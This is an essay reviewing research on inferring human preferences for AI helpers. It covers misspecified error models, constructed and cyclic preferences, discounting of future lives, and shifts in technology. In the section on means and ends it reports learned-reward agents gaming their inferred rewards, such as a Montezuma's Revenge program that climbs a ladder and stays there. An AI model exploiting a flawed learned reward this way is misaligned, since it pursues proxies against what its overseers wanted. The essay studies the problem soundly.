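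When the observer knew the person's bias, seven of the eight biases made the person's wants easier to infer, at some strength, than full rationality did. A driving simulation suggests why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four reward functions tested, so the observer learned almost nothing about what she wanted. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged if she didn't, so her driving revealed more about her wants.

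When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, its inference could be worse than its initial guess. For example, suppose the observer initially thinks the man at the station is equally likely to prefer the restaurant by three points, which is true, or the sandwich by one. The Boltzmann model gives a sandwich purchase a probability of 0.25 per cent in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. After the observer sees him buy a sandwich on a single Friday, the probability it gives the truth falls from 50 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

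The harm from using the wrong error model was much greater than the differences between biases. But an approximate error model still helped. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength, or who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

### Whether small errors stay small

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result suggesting that it may not and another suggesting that it usually will. The paper measures the gap between assumed and actual behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model assigns every action its actual probability and grows as the assumed and actual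 probabilities differ.

Theorem 2 shows that a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour can still lead to a badly wrong inference about their reward when people choose from a continuous range, such as the settings of a dial. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any gap above zero, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that gap of the model's predictions in every situation, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the reward inferred for that person is nevertheless more than half the largest possible.

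Suppose a man who likes a cold room is oddly drawn to a tiny range of settings near the hottest end of his heater's dial. The range is so narrow that he rarely chooses a setting in it, so his behaviour as a whole fits the model very well. But if the one setting we observe falls in that range, we conclude that he loves heat. The proof puts a quirk like this at every observed action. Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice, which seems right, since it would take a lot of bad luck.

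Theorem 3 gives a guarantee on average over the data we might collect:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The guarantee requires both the real and the assumed policies to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters, the unknown numbers that define the reward function. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against one of these numbers, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. The curve then has at most one peak, and a slightly wrong model can move our best estimate only slightly. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. If c is 0.001, the bound rises to 20 for the same divergence, which may be too loose to be useful.

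Sensible behaviour can break the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not from 4 to 6. Seeing someone go up then supports two separate ranges of values, and a small change in the error model could move our estimate from one range to the other.

The bound also weakens when people care about the distant future. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, so a factor near 1 means that later rewards count almost fully. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by getting this factor wrong. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, mistaking 0.49 for 0.5 gives a divergence of at most 0.16, while mistaking 0.98 for 0.99 gives a bound of 200, which is too large to be useful in practice. The real divergence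 may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

The researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. Its estimates improved steadily as the researchers moved the error model from near-perfect play towards the way people really played. But the pad's position was a single number, and the researchers had already built in the assumption that the players wanted to land on it.

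*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2023) defines an error model as robust to a particular departure from it if an observer using the model still learns a reward function equivalent to the true one, given unlimited data. This requires more than a small average error. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all possible policies in the same order.

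Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with finitely many situations and actions, the Boltzmann model recovers the full ranking only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the observer is wrong only about β, which they call the temperature (Theorem 57). A wrong β makes every inferred difference too large or too small but doesn't change the order. For example, if we had assumed β = 1 for the man at the station, we would have inferred a difference of two points instead of one.

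By Theorem 56, the Boltzmann model recovers the best policies under a much wider class of errors. The person must sometimes take every available action and take the best ones most often, but the probabilities are otherwise unrestricted. Suppose a man values three restaurants at 3, 2 and 0, but visits them 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the time because he tends to forget the second, which is down an alley. We would correctly identify his favourite but rank the third restaurant above the second, so if his favourite closed, we would send him to the third when he would prefer the second. The man at the station fails even this weaker condition, since he usually takes the worse option.

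Skalse and Abate also prove that no error model that varies smoothly with the reward function is safe against every small change in behaviour. Their proof uses people who are almost indifferent. Someone who barely prefers tea to coffee behaves very much like someone who barely prefers coffee to tea, although their preferences are opposite. A mistake about someone who hardly cares does them little harm, so this result is less worrying than it sounds.

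Their result about discounting is harder to dismiss, and it seems to contradict the encouraging theorem. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be very far from the true one, because some rewards cancel out and don't affect behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives a person 990 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 points on entry, so the two cancel and the person behaves as if neither existed. If the person's factor is really 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 and the room brings a net gain of 10 points. If everything else in the person's life is worth about a point, entering the room matters more than any of it.

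Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, and they measure error by the distance between its parameters and the true ones. Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely single out one reward function in practice, that very different reward functions can have similar parameters, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. They allow every possible reward function and require a guarantee that holds in the worst case, so it has to cover even the room with its enormous payments.

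Most people would exclude the room, and an observer who excludes such things can tolerate more errors. In Lunar Lander, the researchers excluded nearly everything except the position of the pad. This is reasonable when we already know roughly what a person might want. For a person's wishes about the next thousand years, somebody would have to decide which reward functions to exclude, and any guarantee based on that decision would be only as reliable as the decision.

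### Sharing money with a stranger

Inference can work well when people have few options and understand them. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studies a game in which one person chooses between two ways of paying herself and a stranger. Each payment is a whole number from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. The stranger can't retaliate or bargain, so the choice mostly reflects how the chooser values each person's payment and the gap between them.

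One choice can still have several motives. If someone chooses 3 each for herself and a stranger over 4 for herself and 1 for the stranger, she may be generous, or she may dislike being ahead. A second choice, between 3 each and 3 for herself and 5 for the stranger, can separate these motives. If she is generous, she will give the stranger 5, and if she only dislikes being ahead, she won't mind which she gets. Stanley and colleagues obtained many such comparisons by drawing the payments at random. They tested 526 possible utility functions (here, reward functions) and used the Boltzmann formula to turn values into choice probabilities.

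The researchers first checked in simulations that the method recovered preferences they had chosen. When they applied it to people, most placed some positive weight on a stranger's payment but about nine times as much on their own. People also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding. Other participants then predicted these choices. A model that continually revised its estimates of a chooser's motives matched their predictions better than the alternatives did, including more than 15,000 models that sorted people into types.

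This is good evidence that choices can reveal fairly subtle motives. Boltzmann noise is also a plausible error model, because both options are on the screen and the player doesn't have to look ahead. But the simulations test the inference only on artificial players. The estimates for human players still depend on the assumption that their mistakes were random.

### Checking what was a mistake

Researchers could check these methods against the right answer only where they had chosen that answer themselves. Shah and colleagues placed the rewards in the grids, and Hong and colleagues chose where the landing pad was. Chan and colleagues explain that they simulated people partly because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. Asking people what they want wouldn't solve this problem, because their answers may be biased too.

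Everyday choices do offer a weaker check. If a friend takes the man at the station to the restaurant one Friday and he goes back by himself the following week, most of us would accept that the sandwiches were a mistake. This still relies on an uncontroversial normative assumption. With enough cases like this, we could build a decent error model for choices about lunch and journeys home.

We might apply the same error model to distant outcomes, but only if people make the same kinds of mistakes about them as about near ones. Shah and colleagues had to assume that their demonstrators planned in the same way across similar tasks, but thought that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. A person can learn from hundreds of lunches how well she predicts what she will enjoy, but she has no such experience of choosing what happens centuries after her death.

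Suppose this woman's words and actions give no weight to what happens in 500 years. She may be like the man at the station, and would care a great deal if she thought that far ahead. Or she may have thought about it and not care. A helper who believes she would care might spend her savings on the distant future, while one who believes she doesn't would leave them alone. The man's friend could find out what he preferred by taking him to the restaurant, but nobody can take her 500 years ahead and see what she chooses when she gets back.

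## Inconsistent answers and whether there is one preference to find

Nobody can take this woman 500 years into the future, but a helper can ask her how much she values future people. Suppose it asks how many lives saved a century from now would matter as much as one life saved today. She says 40 on Monday and 50 on Thursday. The following week, it words the question differently, and she says that a life counts the same whenever it is saved, which implies an answer of 1.

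Perhaps she has a number in mind and reports it unreliably. Her answers would then scatter around that number, and averaging more of them would shrink the error. If a single answer is typically off by 10, the average of 100 independent answers is typically off by 1.

Or perhaps she has no number until somebody asks, and puts one together from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*. The average then depends on how often the helper uses each wording. If her answers average 45 with the first wording and 1 with the second, an even mix averages 23, and a mix with nine-tenths of the first averages about 41. With more answers, the helper could estimate the average for each wording more precisely, but it still wouldn't know which wording to use.

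To tell noise from construction, we can randomly assign people to versions of the questions that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as their order. If the answers are a fixed preference plus noise, the groups' averages should come together as more people answer. If a gap remains, noise can't be the whole explanation, but a fixed preference with a steady bias would also leave one. So it helps to check whether the gap shrinks when people have money at stake, know exactly what they are choosing and get some practice, since people often correct their mistakes under those conditions.

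### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ran tests of this kind. They showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70, without mentioning the price. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay for it. They had a real chance of buying one product, under a procedure that gave them no reason to overstate or understate that maximum.

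| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers offered two to three and a half times as much as students with low ones. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one. The students knew which item they liked better but apparently didn't know how much either was worth to them.

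Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. A price of $25 falls inside the range, so the range doesn't determine whether she buys. Whatever she decides becomes a precedent for her later choices. If she agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she will pay more than that for the rare one. Somebody who sees only her later choices will find them orderly and may credit her with a stable preference that she didn't have when she started.

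A student may not know much about keyboards, so the later experiments used an unpleasant high-pitched noise that people could hear in full before they priced it. At MIT, 132 participants listened to 30 seconds of it. One group then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, a second group whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group got no such question. All of them then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of noise, three times each. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over the nine rounds.

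Competition didn't remove the effect of the opening question either. When 53 people bid against one another in groups of six to eight and could see their neighbours' bids, the bids within each group moved closer together, but around an arbitrary price that depended on the group's opening question. The average bid for a minute of noise was 67 cents after a question about 10 cents and $2.11 after a question about a dollar.

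Another experiment tested whether the first answer acts as a precedent. Forty-four participants heard three different noises, with opening questions at 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. For the last noise, those who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. If each question simply pulled the next answer towards it, the first group would have asked for more.

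These samples were small, and the effect may be weaker than reported. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for simple lotteries.

Even a large effect wouldn't prove that people have no fixed preference. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, we could always say that a participant's true price is 47 cents, or 40 or 60, and attribute any different answers to her planner. But a helper could make little use of a fixed price that nobody could identify from her answers.

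Some evidence does point to a fixed preference. In a version of the experiment with longer noises and ten times the money, participants also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or running out of toothpaste at night. Their social security numbers affected the payments they asked for but had no detectable effect on the ranking. They seem to have known how bad the noise was compared with the other annoyances, but to have had trouble expressing that as an amount of money.

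In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. A helper deciding whether to provide or prevent the experience would get no guidance from these people.

### Moral judgements of professional philosophers

Moral judgements might be firmer than judgements about prices, particularly among people who have made a career of them. Philosophers call this the expertise defence. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the website Daily Nous, explains that early experiments had found irrelevant influences almost entirely in laypeople, so defenders could say that nobody had shown the same effects in trained philosophers.

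In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested philosophers and non-philosophers on moral cases. In two of the cases, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing somebody into its path. Both groups were more likely to judge the two actions alike if they read Push first. The order mostly affected their judgement of Switch.

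The order also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. Those who had read Push first were more likely to reject the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. For distant outcomes, this is more troubling than inconsistent judgements about the railway cases themselves. A helper facing a situation that nobody has met before would have no direct judgements to consult, so it would rely on general principles, and the philosophers' view of this principle depended partly on which of two stories they read first.

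In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether the effect would persist under conditions chosen to reduce it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

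The questionnaire also included a choice between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 800 people. The first would save 200 for certain. The second had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read this description and others read an equivalent one that counted deaths, in which the first programme would let 600 people die. People generally prefer the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

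The philosophers were no less susceptible to wording or order than the other academics. Neither the delay nor familiarity with the problems made a difference. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or were experts on these questions, were no less susceptible.

Fifteen seconds is a short time to think, so these results don't settle whether months of reflection would help. They also don't mean that people make up all their moral views on the spot. Judgements of Push moved less than judgements of Switch, so people may have a fairly settled view of Push and a looser view of Switch. But the order of the stories changed the average judgement of Switch, which would not have happened if each reader had one fixed opinion of it and reported that opinion with random error.

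### What a future life is worth

Researchers have asked the public something close to the helper's question. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed 3,000 households and found that the median respondent treated saving one life now as equal to saving about 44 lives in 100 years, which amounts to discounting lives at 3.9 per cent a year. Such figures are useful to governments. In an earlier article, Cropper and colleagues described a heated dispute between the US Office of Management and Budget and the Environmental Protection Agency, which was largely about whether regulators should give less weight to lives saved later.

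At the same rate, one life today would outweigh 44⁵, or about 165 million, lives 500 years from now. Hardly anybody would endorse that if they saw it written out, but it follows from the median answer and the ordinary assumption that the rate stays constant.

The median answer also depends heavily on how the question is asked. A survey can, for example, ask people to choose between two programmes, to rate them, or to fill in the number of future lives that would make them equally good. When 401 people answered different versions, the implied value of future lives varied dramatically, and answers to many versions showed no preference for present generations. Direct choices produced more discounting than filling in a number. When offered a choice between 100 lives now and a larger number later, people may infer that later lives ought to count for less, since otherwise there would be little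 reason to ask.

*Do people favour policies that protect future generations* reports a British survey of nearly 10,000 people whose answers look quite unlike the American ones. Respondents chose among three health policies that would all start next year, run for 30 years and cost the same, but would benefit different generations. Most preferred that their children's and grandchildren's generations benefit at least as much as their own, and they answered a question about flood protection in the same way. They may have been thinking of their own families, so their answers don't flatly contradict those of the American households. We could conclude little from either survey alone about how people value strangers in the year 2500.

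*Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a very small set of interviews about times further ahead. The interviewees couldn't say in the abstract how much they valued lives in the far future, but they could choose between one life today and some number of lives in 500 years. To them, 100 years felt closer because they could imagine grandchildren being alive, while 500 years felt no different from 1,000 or 5,000. At a constant discount rate of 3.9 per cent a year, a life in 500 years would count for about 165 million times as much as a life in 1,000 years.

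The fact that people could answer the choice question doesn't show that they already had a value that the abstract question had missed. The students at MIT could also name a price for a noise, and that didn't show they had a price in mind beforehand.

### Three answers that form a cycle

Suppose the woman has a fund to spend on saving lives and considers three plans. Clinics would save 100 people this year. A sea wall would save 1,000 people a century from now. A trust that nobody may touch for 500 years would then save 10,000 people. She is certain of all three numbers, so doubts about the forecasts don't affect her answers. The helper asks her to compare two plans at a time.

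- Between the clinics and the sea wall, she picks the sea wall, because it saves ten times as many people and some of them may be her great-grandchildren.
- Between the sea wall and the trust, she picks the trust, because she will never meet any of these people and the larger number should decide.
- Between the trust and the clinics, she picks the clinics, because she can't let people die now for the sake of people so remote.

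Each answer is reasonable by itself, but no reward function fits all three. Such a function would have to score the sea wall above the clinics, the trust above the sea wall, and the clinics above the trust, which would put the clinics above themselves. The helper can only get a reward function by treating at least one answer as a mistake.

| Answer discarded | Why it might be the mistake | Resulting order | What happens to the fund |
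|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall over clinics | She was partial to her own descendants | Clinics, trust, sea wall | The helper spends it this year |
| Trust over sea wall | She was impressed by a large number | Sea wall, clinics, trust | The helper builds for the next century |
| Clinics over trust | She was swayed by people she could picture | Trust, sea wall, clinics | The helper locks it away for 500 years |

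All three diagnoses are familiar complaints about human judgement, and nothing in her answers favours one of them.

The helper might ask again in case she slipped once. Suppose it does so for months and gets each of the three answers nine times out of ten. The evidence that her answers form a cycle is now stronger. The Boltzmann model gives each plan a single value, and the closest it can come to all three answers is to give the plans the same value, which predicts that she'll give each answer half the time. An observer who relied on this model would infer that she doesn't care which plan goes ahead, and would treat the answers she gives 90 per cent of the time as noise.

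If she gave one answer less often than the others, the helper could discard it. This rule is sensible, but it assumes that the least frequent answer is the mistaken one, and how often she gives each answer may depend on the wording.

A helper that doesn't notice the cycle can accidentally decide the outcome by the order of its questions. If it asks about the clinics and the sea wall first, then compares the winner with the trust, the trust wins. If it starts with the sea wall and the trust, the clinics win, and if it starts with the trust and the clinics, the sea wall wins.

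Cycles may not be common. Hammitt and Tunçel (2023) had people compare three schedules for reducing their own risk of death, all with the same gain in life expectancy, and almost 90 per cent gave answers that could be put in a consistent order. But someone who chose by tossing a coin would avoid a cycle 75 per cent of the time. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembered all her earlier choices and wanted to be consistent would never produce a cycle, even if her first choices had been arbitrary.

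### Whether a rational agent lies underneath

Economists have had the same argument about ordinary consumers. Behavioural welfare economists keep the traditional aim of giving people what they prefer, but first try to correct people's choices for bias. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this "preference purification" treats a human being as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They argued that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

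A canteen example illustrates their objection. Suppose a man takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, and we want to know which he would choose if position had no influence on him. We might imagine him with perfect information, unlimited attention and faultless logic, so that he can work out exactly how the cake will affect his health. But if seeing cake up close makes him want it more, that isn't an error of reasoning, and better reasoning may not remove the effect. We also can't find out what he really wants by arranging the counter neutrally, because something has to be at the front.

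Purification attributes the effect of position to the planner. We could instead attribute it to the reward function and say that cake at the front and cake at the back are different things to him, since his behaviour fits either explanation.

One way to look for the inner agent is to treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power, perhaps in our ancestors' environment. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that this could in theory explain many apparent biases as good use of scarce resources. But they think it would be extremely hard in practice, and that it relies on people having roughly the same goals as evolution, which they say is certainly false.

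Still, Infante and his colleagues' objection is weaker for much of daily life, because many everyday preferences are stable. Almost all the business students preferred the keyboard to the trackball, whatever their social security numbers were. Changing the order of questions is unlikely to make people prefer spoiled milk to fresh. And a helper can correct some mistakes without assuming that anyone has consistent preferences about everything. The driver who thinks the bypass takes 30 minutes is wrong about a fact, and a helper can tell her the true time without a theory of an agent inside her.

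Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe one school that assumes people already have preferences and another that assumes people construct them to suit the task. They say most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when something is new to them. If so, the first school can be right about familiar choices, such as lunch, and the second about unfamiliar ones, such as sea walls and 500-year trusts.

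Practice with the unfamiliar choices would not necessarily help. In the noise experiments, people settled into steady prices, but around an arbitrary starting point. If the woman gave the same answer about future lives every year for 20 years, she might have a deep conviction, or she might remember her first answer.

### Leaving some comparisons open

A helper could record only the preferences that are settled instead of looking for a single answer. A person's preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. We can represent this by replacing her one reward function with a set of reward functions, and saying that she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher number.

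Suppose everything the woman has said fits a weight of anywhere from 1/44 to 1 for a life saved in a century, where a life saved today counts as 1. Compare the clinics, which save 100 people now, with sea walls that save different numbers of people in a century. A wall that saves 50 people is worth at most 50 lives today, so the clinics rank higher at every weight in that range. A wall that saves 5,000 is worth at least about 114, so the wall ranks higher at every weight. The wall that saves 1,000 is worth between about 23 and 1,000, so the ranking depends on the weight, and she has no preference yet.

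This differs from indifference. If she were exactly indifferent between the clinics and the wall, she would prefer the wall once it saved one more person. With incomplete preferences, she still can't rank the two when the wall saves 1,001 people instead of 1,000. Incomplete preferences seem to describe fairly well how many people feel about such choices, and they let a helper act on the clear cases without claiming to know the answer in the others.

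The helper still has to decide which answers to use in building the set, though. The limits of 1/44 and 1 came from different wordings, and another wording might have widened or narrowed the range. The set also doesn't preserve her answers about the three plans. If it contains one reward function for each way of repairing the cycle, then for any two plans, at least one function favors the first and at least one favors the second. The helper would therefore have to discard all three answers and say that she has no preference between any of the plans.

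When the functions disagree, the helper needs a rule for what to do, and obvious rules can give different answers depending on whether it counts in present or future lives. If it takes the midpoint between weights of 1/44 and 1, a future life counts for about 0.51 of a present one, which makes the sea wall worth 511 present lives and puts it ahead of the clinics. But the same range can be written as 1 to 44 future lives for each present one. The midpoint is then 22.5, which makes the wall worth only 44 present lives and puts the clinics ahead. Choosing the plan with the better worst case has the same flaw. In present lives, the clinics are worth 100 for certain and the wall might be worth only 23, so the rule picks the clinics. It picks the wall if the helper counts in future lives, because the wall is then worth 1,000 for certain and the clinics might be worth only 100.

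If the helper treats either plan as acceptable whenever she prefers neither, a series of acceptable choices can leave her worse off. Suppose she starts with a wall that would save 1,001 people. The helper swaps it for the clinics, then later swaps the clinics for a wall that would save 1,000. Each swap is allowed because she has no preference between the two plans involved. But the final wall would save one fewer person with nothing gained in return, and every function in the set ranks it below the first. The helper can prevent this by never accepting a plan worse than one it has already given up. But then its first choice, which her preferences did not determine, restricts all the later ones, much as the first bottle of wine set the price of the second.

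It could also wait for her to make up her mind. In the meantime the clinics don't open, and the 100 people they would have saved this year die.

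## Applying present preferences to new technologies and long time spans

Suppose the woman with the fund does make up her mind, and the helper identifies the kinds of mistakes she makes and finds a reward function that accounts for everything she has done. The helper still has to apply that reward function to a world centuries away, with machines that don't exist yet and plans far longer than any she has made.

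A helper could easily apply a person's present preferences if conditions stayed as they are. Skalse and Abate showed that if the helper knows the person is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks her policies in the same order, so the helper can use any of them. This guarantee depends on the *transition dynamics* (the rules that determine which outcomes follow from which actions) and the discount factor staying fixed. New technology changes the transition dynamics, and anyone planning for centuries has reason to change the discount factor.

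### A technology that changes the odds

A farmer decides each spring whether to breed her cow. Not breeding is worth 0 to her. Breeding is equally likely to produce a male or a female calf, and we infer from how often she does it that it is worth 1 to her on average. She may value any calf at 1, or she may value a male at 3 and a female at −1 because she raises cattle for beef and males grow heavier. Both possibilities average to 1, so she would breed the cow equally often in either case.

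Now suppose the breeding company starts sorting its semen so that every calf is female, and stops selling unsorted semen. Breeding is still worth 1 to a farmer who likes any calf, but it is worth −1 to the beef farmer, who should not breed the cow. A helper that had watched a farmer breed the cow for 20 years would not know which of the two kinds of farmer she was.

| Reward for a male and a female calf | Breeding when 50% of calves are female | When 51% are female | When all are female |
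|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 1 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 101 and −99 | 1 | −1 | −99 |

The farmer in the last row is unrealistic, but her case shows why a tiny change can matter. She cares enormously about the sex of the calf, and at even odds her hopes and fears almost cancel out, so a change of one percentage point is enough to turn breeding from a good idea into a bad one.

Skalse and Abate's Theorems 52 and 53 generalise the example to anyone who responds to an uncertain outcome only through its average reward, which includes Boltzmann-rational people and people who always take the best action. By Theorem 52, if the transition dynamics change in even one situation, some reward functions that predicted the same behaviour before the change have different best policies after it. Theorem 53 concerns how far such reward functions can disagree after the change, on a scale from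 0 (they rank all policies in the same order) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). Whatever behaviour we observe, we can find two reward functions that both fit it and whose disagreement is as close to 1 as we like.

In one example, an agent walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right may also carry it diagonally up or down, with equal chance. Two reward functions both make a step to the right worth 1 on average and a step to the left worth −1. Once the floor is dry and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, one function still rewards going right, but the other now rewards going left.

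Outcomes that can't happen yet are the extreme case because their probability is 0. They don't affect the expected reward of any action, so we can assign them any reward without changing what we expect the person to do today. However long we watch the farmer breed cows, we won't learn what she would think of one that lived for 200 years.

These are again worst-case results, and small changes become harmless if we rule out extreme rewards. Suppose we know that the farmer values no calf above 3 or below −3. Moving from 50 to 51 per cent female then leaves breeding worth at least 0.96, but moving to 100 per cent could make it worth as little as −1. So a helper could rely on what it has learned when a technology changes the odds slightly, but not when the technology determines an outcome that used to be left to chance.

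Skalse and Abate also consider an observer that favours simple reward functions. If people's real reward functions are usually simple too, this observer will usually come close to the truth, provided that the simple candidates don't disagree with one another in the same way. They do disagree in the farmer's case. The simplest account is that she likes calves, but "she likes male calves and loses money on female ones" is also fairly simple, and it is true of many beef farmers.

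### A longer view

A man chooses to keep a bottle of wine for a year instead of drinking it tonight, which would be worth 0.85 to him. His discount factor is 0.9, so a reward next year counts for nine-tenths of the same reward now.

Perhaps keeping the bottle gives him nothing and drinking the matured wine is worth 1. Waiting is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.85. Or perhaps owning the bottle and looking forward to drinking it is worth 1.8, but drinking it disappoints him and is worth −1. Waiting is then worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1), which is also 0.9.

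A helper that uses a discount factor of 0.99 on his behalf reaches a different answer under each account. Under the first, waiting is now worth 0.99, so he should keep the bottle. Under the second, waiting is worth 1.8 − 0.99 = 0.81, so he should drink it tonight.

The helper has good reasons to use a different discount factor from his. At 0.9 a year, a reward 500 years away counts for less than one part in 10²², so a helper that kept his factor would effectively ignore the distant future. At 0.99, the same reward counts for about one part in 150. He may also discount partly because he expects to die, but that reason doesn't apply to a helper that will outlive him. And if asked, he might say that people born later matter just as much. So even if the helper knows that his factor is 0.9, it may still need to know what he would want at a different one.

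Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 54 that this problem arises for any change in the discount factor, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next. They also prove, in Theorem 55, that the disagreement can again come arbitrarily close to a complete reversal. If owning the bottle were worth 18 and drinking it −19, waiting would still be worth 0.9 at the man's own discount factor, but only 0.71 at a factor of 0.91. As with the room that gave 990 points on entry and took away 1,000 on exit, the added rewards cancel at only one discount factor. Adding rewards in this way is called potential shaping.

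How much freedom does this leave? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer the question for a close relative of the Boltzmann model. Let v be the total value of being in a situation, counting everything that follows from it. They show that we can choose any numbers at all for v, and there will be exactly one reward function that fits both those numbers and the behaviour:

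reward for an action = λ × log(its probability) + v(now) − γ × expected v(next)

γ is the discount factor and λ measures how much the person varies their actions. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 10 situations and three actions in each, a reward function has 30 numbers. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour determines only 20 numbers, two per situation. The other 10 are undetermined, one for each situation. Cao and colleagues conclude that the basic difficulty is separating what people get from a situation now from what they expect it to lead to.

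### Means and ends

Most things people pursue are at least partly means to something else. A woman who runs every morning may like running, or she may dislike it and do it to be fit. As long as running is the way to get fit, a helper that encourages her to run does well in either case. If somebody invents a pill that does the same for her heart and muscles, she should keep running only if she likes it.

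Confusing means with ends can also do damage without any new technology. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe an agent that can reach a large reward only by passing through an unpleasant situation, where it loses 1 point. People want to reach the unpleasant situation because the reward comes next. Suppose an observer infers from this that the situation itself is worth a twentieth of the large reward. If the large reward is big enough and opportunities to earn it are rare enough, a program that maximises the inferred rewards will stay in the unpleasant situation forever, losing a point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

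In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and several colleagues, people compared short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and a program learned a reward function from their choices. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, so people preferred clips that showed progress up the ladder, and the program climbed to the top and stayed there.

Van Roy describes a remedy he developed with Henrik Marklund. Their model of how people choose assumes that they judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the position where it ends, and it learns the two separately. This should help with ladders. But it relies on people having a good idea of what each position leads to, and a person choosing between ways of life in the year 2500 has very little idea of that.

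### Concepts that stop applying

Under some new conditions, the terms a person has used to describe what she wants may no longer have a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them at all. It has to translate its goal into the terms of the new model before it can act on that goal.

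De Blanc tested a method of translation on a very small world. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program matched each place in the new corridor to one or more places in the old one, looking for the match that let each model best reproduce the other's predictions. It matched each end to the corresponding old end, and divided the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most of us would have said.

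That goal was easy to translate because the corridor still has a right-hand end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, de Blanc's match would give full value to the fourth of the five places and about half value to the third. The third place in the old corridor was two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the new corridor, the third place fits the first description and the fourth place fits the second, and the agent never had a reason to consider which description it cared about. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large models. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

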